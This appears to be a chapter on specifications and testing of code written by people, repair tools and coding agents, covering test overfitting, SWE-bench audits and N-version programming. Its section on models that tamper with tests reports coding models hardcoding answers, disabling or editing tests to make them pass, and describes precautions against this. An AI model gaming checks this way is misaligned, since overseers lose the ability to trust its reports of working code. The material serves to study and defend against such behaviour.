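### Choosing between programs that fit the same examples

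Examples avoid unreadable notation, since almost anyone can say whether an output is right. But they are ambiguous, because a tool like FlashFill may find many programs that fit all the examples a user gives.

Suppose a user has a column of product references and wants the middle part of each. The user types 1234 next to "AB-1234-X" and 5678 next to "CD-5678-Y". At least four simple programs fit both examples:

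| Program | "AB-1234-X" | "CD-5678-Y" | "ABC-1234-X" | "AB-12-34-X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters 4 to 7 | 1234 | 5678 | -123 | 12-3 |
| All the digits | 1234 | 5678 | 1234 | 1234 |
| Text between the first two hyphens | 1234 | 5678 | 1234 | 12 |
| Text between the first and last hyphens | 1234 | 5678 | 1234 | 12-34 |

The second example does not distinguish between the four programs, because it has the same form as the first and all four pass it. A hundred more references of that form would not help either.

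A tool could pick the simplest program and hope it is the right one, or it could look for a distinguishing input to ask the user about, one on which the remaining programs give different outputs. The reference "ABC-1234-X" would rule out only the first program if the user answered 1234. The reference "AB-12-34-X" is a better choice because all four programs give different outputs for it, so if the user answers with any of those outputs, only one program remains.

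The user might also give an answer that no program produced, such as 34, which means the right program was not among the candidates and the tool has to search more widely. If the user replies instead that no reference ever has three hyphens, the last two programs are equally good, at least until someone changes the format of the references.

If every question ruled out half the candidates, ten questions would reduce a thousand programs to one. But the user also has to be able to answer the questions, so a realistic reference that separates the programs into three groups may be better than a string of random punctuation that separates them into ten.

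Distinguishing inputs work for English descriptions too. The four readings of the octal function in the previous section all fit its English description. Asking the user what "100000" should return separates them into three groups, since only the two readings with large integers agree. Asking about "-17" then separates those two. A user who would never have thought to mention 16-bit integers can answer both questions.

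Longer examples have a similar weakness. In the 1980s the WATSON system produced formal specifications for process-control software from scenarios, which are records of how a system typically operates. According to *Inferring Formal Software Specifications from Episodic Descriptions* (1987), it generalised the scenarios into rules linking stimuli to responses, then changed and extended the rules to fix inconsistencies and fill gaps. Typical scenarios contain little information about unusual events, so the rules for those events most need a person to confirm them.

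### Testing a specification with wrong programs

Engineers can find weaknesses in a specification by checking whether it rejects programs they know are wrong.

For example, a function that should sort a list of numbers might receive the input [3,1,2]. If each item in the output is 1, 2 or 3, there are 40 possible outputs of up to three items. The table shows how many of them each version of the specification accepts.

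| Specification | Outputs accepted | A wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | 20 | [] |
| It is in order and has the same length as the input | 10 | [1,1,1] |
| It is in order and has the same items, each the same number of times | 1 | None |

The empty-list function from the previous section satisfies the first version of the specification, and a program that fills the list with copies of its smallest item satisfies the second, so both versions are too weak. The third allows only [1,2,3] as output.

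The choice of input also matters. Suppose the specification required the same length and the same items, but not the same number of each. For [3,1,2] it would still accept only [1,2,3], so it would look complete. But for [3,1,1] it would accept [1,3,3], which is in order, has three items and contains only 1s and 3s. This mistake is easy to miss because most readers assume that "the same items" includes the counts.

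A specification can also be too strong, meaning it rejects an output the user would accept. For example, a sorting specification that requires each item to be greater than the one before rejects [1,1,3], the correct result for [3,1,1]. Checking the specification against wrong programs won't reveal this fault, so engineers need to check it against correct outputs for varied inputs, including awkward ones such as empty lists and lists with repeated items.

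A vacuous specification rules out no programs. "If the list has fewer than zero items, the output is in order" is true of every program, because no list meets the condition. A long formal specification can be vacuous in a less obvious way, because two of its assumptions can't both hold. Every correct program passes, so the engineer may suspect nothing until a wrong program passes too. Swartout's explainer reported a similar problem, constraints that never had any effect.

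Djinnlang's uniqueness proof detects many weak specifications without needing any wrong programs. But a specification that requires descending order also allows only one output, so it passes even if the user wanted ascending order. Sometimes a specification should also allow several outputs. For example, a company sorting its customers by surname may not care which of two customers called Smith comes first.

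Someone has to think of the wrong programs, and a language model is well suited to the job. An engineer can ask it for the most useless program that satisfies the specification. If the model finds a useless one, the specification needs another condition, and the program usually suggests which one. If it doesn't, the specification may be strong enough, or the model may have missed a loophole.

### Specifications written by language models

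Language models can write formal specifications as well as programs. In December 2025 Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, surveyed tools for turning ordinary requirements or code into formal statements. These are some of the results they collected:

| Tool | What it produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AssertLLM | Assertions, statements that must hold at a given point, for hardware designs | 89% correct |
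| Laurel | Helper assertions for programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification | Over 50% successful |
| Req2Spec | Formal versions of automotive requirements from Bosch | 71% converted |
| SpecGen | Specifications for existing programs | Succeeded on 279 of 384 programs (73%) |

The figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Beg and colleagues concluded that models were more reliable at single assertions than at full contracts, which require understanding how several parts of a program interact. Contracts for Java programs often failed automatic verification even when they seemed right to a reader. Much of this research used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and models of similar age, and current models would probably do considerably better.

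Better models don't change what such figures measure. SpecGen uses feedback from a verifier to improve its specifications, but a verifier only checks whether a program and a specification agree. The specification "the output is a list" agrees with every sorting program, right or wrong. If a program contains a bug, a specification that describes the bug will also agree with the program. A conversion rate has a similar limitation, since the formal version an engineer gets may mean something slightly different from the original requirement.

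A more informative test would check each specification against some programs known to be correct and others known to be wrong. It would report the share of correct programs that the specification rejects, which shows whether it is too strong, and the share of wrong programs that it accepts, which shows whether it is too weak. A vacuous specification would accept every program, including all the wrong ones, but a single accuracy figure could hide this.

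In early experiments by Beg and colleagues, at least one of the researchers, with expertise in formal methods, checked every specification the model wrote instead of relying on the verifier. They checked that each specification was complete and matched the intended behaviour, then put the corrected parts back into the prompts. This is practical for a few small programs but too much work for everything a coding agent writes in a day.

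Models have had some success at finding faults in requirements. The survey mentions a NASA verification project in which a model helped uncover errors in requirements, and a tool called SAT-LLM that combines a model with a logic solver to detect requirements that contradict each other. SAT-LLM achieved an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no missed contradictions and no false alarms. A machine can find contradictions like these without knowing what anyone wanted.

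Having the same model write both the specification and the code adds risk. If the model misreads the request, both may contain the same mistake, and a proof that they agree will still succeed. A team can reduce the risk by settling the specification with a person before any code exists, or by having a separate model write the specification from the original request.

### Whether users can judge a specification

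All these methods end with a person deciding whether something is right. One objection is that few people can read formal notation. Swartout's description of formal languages supports this objection, and so does the harbour specification, whose author knew Gist and still missed a mistake in his own text. If a customer approves a formula without understanding it, the approval is not evidence that the formula is right.

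One reply is to let people judge the program's behaviour instead. A fuzzer could generate many varied runs, and a tool could ask the user which ones look wrong and why. The tool could then infer general properties from the answers. The octal questions above work this way. But each answer covers only one case, and the inferred property is another guess, so the tool should test each property with a new case before relying on it.

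An agent could also read existing code and propose properties for the user to accept or reject. This takes little effort from the user, but it can turn bugs into requirements. An agent reading the octal program that wraps silently could correctly infer that "200132" returns 90. A busy user who saw this property in a list of fifty might well accept it.

Tools could also let users point at part of a program and write down what they expect of it. These expectations would probably be close to what users care about, since users choose the subject themselves. But the expectations would omit whatever users take for granted, which is where requirements tend to have gaps.

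English paraphrases help too, although they bring back some of the ambiguity that formal notation removed. A user could approve "the output has the same items as the input" without knowing whether the formula counts repeated items. Showing beside the sentence whether the formula accepts [1,3,3] as an output for [3,1,1] would make this clear. Paraphrases therefore work best with examples chosen to resolve possible ambiguities in the wording.

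A customer and an engineer can share the checking. The customer answers questions about concrete cases, and the engineer, who knows the notation, reads the formulas for the parts where a mistake would be most serious. How well this works depends on the people as much as on the logic, so the designers of such tools need to watch real users make decisions with them. People who are asked too many questions will answer carelessly. Balzer and colleagues thought in 1977 that their system would ask too few questions to annoy anyone, but their largest example had nine statements. For a large program, the tool should first ask about the cases where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

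## Testing code against checks it was not fitted to

People usually check code against an agreed specification by running tests. Each test needs an input and a test oracle, which determines the right output and may be a value that somebody wrote down, a reference program or a person. Even when the oracles are correct, code can pass the tests used to choose it but fail the requirement behind them. This is called test overfitting, and the table of six octal answers mentioned earlier is an extreme case.

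Much of what researchers know about test overfitting comes from automated program repair. A repair tool searches for a patch, a change to the code that fixes a fault in a program. Most early tools had no information about a program's purpose beyond its tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Coding agents have far more information than those tools did, but they too run tests, revise the code and often stop when the tests pass.

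### How GenProg searched for repairs

GenProg became the best-known repair tool after its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. It needs the program's code and a set of tests. The tests that already pass represent behaviour to keep, and at least one failing test represents the bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the search:

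1. GenProg runs the tests and notes which statements the program executes when a test fails. These are the places it may change.
2. It generates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
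4. It selects patches at random, favouring high scores, then combines and alters them to make the next generation.
5. It stops when a patched program passes every test or when time runs out. It then removes any part of the successful patch that the tests don't require.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the requirement. If two patches pass every test, GenProg has no reason to prefer the correct one.

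### What the repairs actually did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the 414 patches behind the claim of 55 repairs. Only 110 produced the right output on all the tests GenProg had used. Of those, 104 merely deleted functionality or did the equivalent. Five patches were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

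The other 304 patches had passed because of faults in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reads the results. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually signals that it finished without an error. A patch that produced the wrong image could therefore pass.

The harness for PHP, a programming language, also let a patch change how its own test script ran. The bugs were in the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP too, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter. GenProg accepted a patch if it read an exit code of 0. This happened when all the tests passed, but also when the patch made the script report success despite a failed test or crash in a way that the harness didn't register. Of the 196 PHP patches GenProg accepted, 29 passed the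 tests.

GenProg made random edits and had no representation of the checks used to score them, so it could not have been trying to deceive anyone. It still produced code that exploited those checks, because a search keeps whatever scores well.

Patches that deleted code could pass the tests because often only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature removed the failure. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the patches removed the check, reopening a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code. To test how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

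They also repaired the harness, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones. This is still an improvement for whoever is responsible for the code, because an unfixed bug is easier to deal with than one that only appears fixed.

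Qi and colleagues concluded that a weak set of tests may be adequate for human developers but far too weak for a machine that searches for any way to pass them. Human developers understand the application and want it to work, so they rarely delete a feature to satisfy a test. The conclusion applies to any automatic programmer, so a team that has relied on its tests for years can't assume they are good enough for an agent.

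### Testing repairs with a second set of tests

A held-out test is one whose content and results played no part in producing or choosing the code. Smith and colleagues used such tests to measure overfitting. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from a university programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's description. The researchers generated most of the other by analysing the instructor's solution so that the tests covered every branch of it.

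When GenProg used the instructor's tests to construct patches, the median patch passed 75 percent of the other set. GenProg produced better patches when it had more tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was at least as likely to break something as to fix something. The students' patches overfitted too, and the difference between theirs and GenProg's was not statistically significant. The programs were only about 20 lines long, so the 75 percent figure should not be applied to large software. Their small size does make it easy to see what goes wrong.

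One assignment was to return the median, or middle value, of three numbers. A student's version worked except when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. GenProg, this time using the generated tests, added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. It also removed one of the student's correct conditions.

| Input | Median | Student's version | After GenProg's patch |
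|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (used for the repair) | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the six tests used for the repair had a first number larger than the second, and in that test the third number happened to be the median, so the new rule gave the right answer whenever a test reached it. The faulty program passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the "repaired" one passed five.

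With a different random starting point, GenProg found a much better patch, which returned the third number only after ruling out the other two. Both patches passed the same six tests, but a held-out test for each of the six possible orders of three distinct numbers would have distinguished them.

### How many wrong patches pass

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the candidate patches available to two later tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the same bugs, leaving out the 36 that had turned out to be deliberate changes. For 45 of the 69, the tools could not have produced a correct patch. For most of the rest, they could have produced only one. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and in some cases a thousand times. For PHP they were only tens of times as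 common, which Long and Rinard attributed to its much larger set of tests.

Suppose one correct patch and 500 wrong ones pass the tests. A tool that picks among them at random will be right, on average, once in 501 attempts. If better tests eliminate nine tenths of the wrong patches, it will be right once in 51, which is a large improvement but still leaves it wrong about 98% of the time.

Letting the tools try more kinds of change often worsened their results. The larger range included correct patches for more bugs, but testing took longer, and the tools were more likely to find a plausible but wrong patch first.

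Information from outside the tests helped Prophet find correct patches. It learned from human-written patches which changes tend to be right, and it tried those first. Its standard range of changes included a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The same was true for 11 bugs with SPR, which relied on hand-written rules.

A language model has learned from much more human code than Prophet, so its plausible patches (those that pass the tests) should be correct far more often than GenProg's, and the old ratios don't apply to it. But much of that improvement would come from the model's knowledge, not from the tests. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as a rule that exists only in one company's old software, weak tests offer as little protection as they did in 2016.

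### False passes among coding agents

The best evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 developers screened the collection. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counts 133 entries in its public ranking by September 2025, most of them from companies. Faulty tests can therefore distort claims about commercial products as well as research results.

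In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches failed. One of them made the web framework Django encode session data in a form that the existing decoding function couldn't read.

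They then compared each patch with the developers' fix by differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Their tool, PatchDiff, has a language model read both patches and write tests that one should pass and the other fail. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude any with unstable results. PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 215 of these had passed every developer test.

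In one example, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off, because a check wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also points whose coordinates really were imaginary. GenProg's libtiff patches had similarly removed a faulty check.

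A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, so the number of wrong patches in the sample is between 22 and 73. Half of the 22 broke something unrelated to the issue, and six fixed only part of the issue. Compared with the developers' fixes, agents added behaviour much more often than they left it out.

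Later audits found more false passes. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. One of them, UTBoost, corrected the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this fix alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. Another, SWE-ABS, introduced stronger tests for Verified, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, about a fifth. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, since stronger tests can be too strict.

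Some agents are tested against an even weaker oracle than SWE-bench's. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) had models repair crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A patch passed if the crash didn't recur during ten minutes of attempts on 26 virtual machines. The researchers read 31 patches by GPT-4o and judged 10 plausibly correct, 7 helpful but not aimed at the root cause, and 14 wrong. They judged patches by similarity to the developers' fix, so they may have rejected some unusual but valid repairs. Even so, the absence of a crash is hardly better evidence of a correct repair than libtiff's exit code of 0.

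### Revising code until the tests pass

An agent fixing a new bug often has no test for it, so it writes one and revises the code until the test passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this practice. For each of 449 tasks, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue, both using the same language model. If the patch failed that test, the model could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the model had never seen.

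With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the original patches passed the generated test. Revision brought the total to 251.

| | Before revision | After revision | Added by revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated test | 229 | 251 | 22 |
| Also pass the hidden evaluation | 179 | 187 | 8 |
| Fail the hidden evaluation | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| Share that fail | 21.8% | 25.5% | 63.6% |

The generated tests alone would show 22 more successes after revision, but 14 of those patches were wrong. Of the other eight, one had passed the hidden tests before revision. Two other patches went from right to wrong, so the net gain was five correct patches.

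The revised patches were always likely to do worse, because revision began only when the patch and the test disagreed, and in many of those cases the test was at fault. Revising correct code to satisfy a faulty test can only make it worse. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that the test-writing system produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix for only 63 percent of the tasks.

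In one task, Django's administration pages displayed stored data with single quotation marks instead of the double ones that JSON requires. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted that value correctly, but whenever a conversion failed, it displayed the placeholder used for empty values. The developers' tests included a value that JSON can't represent, which the page should have shown as text instead of the placeholder.

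Ahmed and colleagues hid the generated test from the model and told it only whether the patch had passed. In the strictest version, 14 more patches passed the generated test, and 8 of those failed the hidden evaluation. Concealing a test's text therefore doesn't make it a held-out test if the agent keeps learning the result. Access to the developers' own tests reduced the problem, but 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests still broke something else that used to work.

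These experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long superseded, so 25.5 percent is not an estimate for current models. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. One agent writes a test from the issue without seeing any attempted repair. The system checks that the test fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test. A separate agent revises the code up to five times but can't change the test. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

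| Model repairing the code | Model writing the tests | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | Qwen-3.5-35B | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 65.3% |

Qwen-3.5-35B, a much smaller model, did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22.2 percent of its attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two copies of the small model, one trained for testing and the other for repair, together solved 72.6 percent of the tasks.

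A strong recent model can therefore write tests that improve its own code, at least when it writes them separately. But the improvement was small on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.6 to 62.3 percent. Feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised the score to 73.4 percent. The generated tests probably helped less because Pro tasks require more behaviours at once, while each generated set concentrated on one. Tao and colleagues report how many tasks the agents solved, but not how many patches passed the frozen test and were still wrong, so their results don't update the 25.5 percent figure.

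### Models that tamper with tests

In most of these cases the code was too narrow. A model can also write the expected answers into the program, as Regehr observed, or interfere with the tests. Baker and colleagues, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that training advanced models to do better on large coding tasks could teach them to disable tests instead of improving the code. Such training rewards whatever makes the tests pass, much as GenProg's search did.

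These observations show that tampering happens, but not how often current models do it in ordinary work. The precautions are much the same either way, because they depend on the evidence each kind of tampering leaves. Answers written into the program fail on new inputs. A disabled or altered test shows up when somebody runs the original tests on the finished code. A change to the harness has no effect if the final run uses a copy the agent could never edit.

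Tao and colleagues built some of these precautions into their system. For every check, it starts from a clean copy of the project and adds only the frozen test and the changes to the program. During training, a patch that modified the tests earned no reward.

Letting a model edit tests makes passing results harder to interpret, even if the model doesn't cheat. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment with Claude, 4 of the 22 new passes involved a change to the test. Some of those changes may have corrected a bad test, but a reviewer who sees only that the tests pass can't tell whether the program improved or the test became more lenient.

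### Tests that reject valid code

A test can also fail code that meets the requirement. For example, the English description of the octal function doesn't mention plus signs. A test that requires −1 for "+17" would reject a program that returned 15, although both results fit a reasonable reading of the description.

Strengthening a set of tests increases this risk, especially when the new tests come from an existing solution. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before their main evaluation and revised or removed new tests in 53 of them because those tests depended on particular details of the developers' fix. About a tenth of the tasks therefore had a flawed new test, but this doesn't measure the share of valid patches that the tests rejected.

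OpenAI found similar faults in the original tests. It chose 138 of the 500 tasks because models had solved them inconsistently, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found tests that accepted only one implementation, and others that checked requirements missing from the issue. Since OpenAI selected tasks that were likely to have problems, its audit doesn't show how common such tests are across the benchmark.

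Checks that are too strict can reject correct code, and this is easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, a filter that rejects patches when they change the program's behaviour in suspicious ways. In one sample it removed 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. But it also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by the projects' own developers. In a later study of ten repair tools, PATCH-SIM reduced the number of cases in which a tool's first choice was correct from 176 to 127.

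Tests, like specifications, therefore need checking against both wrong and correct programs, and a single reference solution isn't enough. Wu and colleagues also describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many patches for each task. The best test generator distinguished the faulty code from the developers' fix on 59 percent of tasks, but it both accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled wrong on only 9 percent. The labels came from the original benchmarks' tests, so some may be wrong too.

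An agent that keeps revising will eventually fit its code to an unfair test and give up a better solution to do so. If developers use the same test to train or compare models, its unfairness also distorts their results. So when code fails a test, someone should check the test against the requirement before sending the code back.

### Which tests to hold back, who writes them and what to record

The tests should be split before the agent starts. The agent needs some tests to work with, normally the project's existing ones and a few examples of the new behaviour. The held-out tests should cover the same requirements with different inputs, including every restriction and the awkward cases. Choosing them at random may leave a requirement without one. For the median function, a sensible split would be one example in the request and six held-out tests, one for each order of three different numbers.

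A person or a separate model should write the held-out tests from the specification, without seeing the agent's code. Tao and colleagues point out that separate agents can still misread an issue in the same way, so a person should check the expected results of the most important tests.

Tests generated from the existing program have a more limited use, because they record what it does now, including its bugs. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that added such tests during repair. The tests reduced new damage in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but where the original repair was incomplete, they improved it in two cases and made it worse in two.

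Before using a new test, the team should confirm that it fails on the old code, since a test that already passes isn't checking the requested change. If possible, they should also run it on two different correct solutions and a few wrong ones. A coverage tool can show whether the tests execute every line the agent changed. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the generated tests ran a smaller share of the changed lines in overfitted patches than in correct ones. High coverage proves little by itself, because a test may execute a line without checking its result.

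The team should run the held-out tests only after the agent has finished, on a clean copy of the project and with a harness the agent couldn't change. If the agent learns that its code failed them, the tests are no longer held out, even if it never sees their text. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The team therefore needs some new tests for the next final check whenever it sends code back for revision.

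For each failure, someone has to decide whether the code is wrong, the test is wrong, or the specification doesn't settle the matter. Reviewers should be able to give the third answer, since Wang and colleagues needed it for two thirds of the patches they inspected, and people who judge patches often disagree. That answer usually means the specification needs another sentence.

The table below adapts a list that Wu and colleagues proposed for research on program repair.

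| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| The request, any changes to it, and the model's version | Shows what the agent was trying to do |
| Every test, error message and result that the agent received | Shows which tests were still held out at the end |
| The number of attempts and how the team chose among them | Shows how many chances there were to pass by luck |
| Each test's result, including skipped tests, timeouts and retries | Separates a real pass from a test that never ran |
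| Each disputed failure, the decision and the reason | Shows whether the code, the test or the specification changed |

A team fixing an open bug doesn't have the developers' solution that PatchDiff used for comparison, but it can compare the new program with the old one. Running both on the same inputs shows where their behaviour differs, and someone can then check whether the request called for each change. With SymPy, this could have revealed that the library had stopped rejecting points with imaginary coordinates, which nobody had asked for.

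## Comparing several separately written versions

A team writing a new program has no older version to compare it with. The team can instead have several versions written separately from the same specification, run them on the same inputs and see where their outputs differ. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, so comparing the versions on a million inputs takes little more human effort than comparing them on ten.

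In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed going further and running all the programs in the finished system. In N-version programming, N teams write the program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't make another more likely to fail on it. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

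Testing can hardly demonstrate that level of reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a program fails on at most one input in 1,000, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. Voting seemed to avoid this problem. Some supporters thought each version would need less testing than a single program would, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

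By the mid-1980s a few critical systems ran two separately written programs. One pair controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and another controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program called the Launch Interceptor. It reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch a missile at whatever the radar has detected. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss it with each other.

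Each student received 15 worked examples. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 true-or-false results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

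Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the overlap, since each common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent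 in exact arithmetic but not when a computer keeps only a few digits.

Other faults were ordinary slips, such as one student typing `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`. That program passed its 200 tests, then failed 1,297 of the million later tests. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions, which would leave a higher proportion of shared faults in the finished programs. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

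Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. A NASA group had also found dependent failures in 20 programs written under a method close to the one the critics recommended.

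Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a better reason not to generalise from the size of the effect. The Launch Interceptor program combines many of its conditions with OR, which gives "true" if any condition is true. A mistake in one condition therefore stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Two unrelated mistakes can become visible on the same inputs because those are the inputs on which nothing hides them. Bishop estimated that this could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, so the program may be close to a worst case.

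### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that writing programs independently doesn't make them fail independently. Their model gives every input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If two programs come independently from that population, the chance that both fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs X that the system will meet, it becomes:

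P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that half of all possible programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 25 inputs in a million (0.005²). Instead, even if their programmers never communicated, they would fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2,500 in a million, or a hundred times as many.

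Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by two different methods, A and B. They replaced the variance with the covariance of the two difficulties, Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)), which is smaller when the inputs that are hard for one method differ from those that are hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Bishop describes such a case, in which one program's faults could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so they were never wrong together. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way for a team to justify assuming in advance that a real system would have negative covariance.

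Anyone who claims a particular reliability for several programs together therefore has to measure it. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs can't be assumed to form a system that fails once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even measurement is not enough for the most critical systems, because no experiment can confirm that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates these systems require.

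### The same specification, given to coding agents

N-version programming used to be too expensive for all but a few industries, but coding agents have made it much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and asked each combination for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Each configuration received the 1986 specification word for word, with 15 examples.

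Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others had produced no usable program at all or one that crashed immediately, and only four failed by giving a wrong answer. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 students' programs. (Ron and colleagues' summary of the older experiment implies that only three of the students' programs never failed, but the 1986 results list six.)

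To predict the number of coincident failures, Ron and colleagues used the same test of independence as Knight and Leveson. If program i fails on a proportion pᵢ of the inputs, and there are N programs, then independence gives these probabilities for a single input:

- No program fails: P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)
- Exactly one fails: P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ)
- Two or more fail: Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

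Multiplying Pₘ by a million inputs gives 115.36 expected coincident failures. The actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher, so the agents' failures were not independent either.

Using different programming languages had little effect. The researchers counted exactly 419 coincident failures within each language, but if the programs had failed independently, they would have expected only 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code's recount gives slightly different numbers but leads to the same conclusion. Many pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

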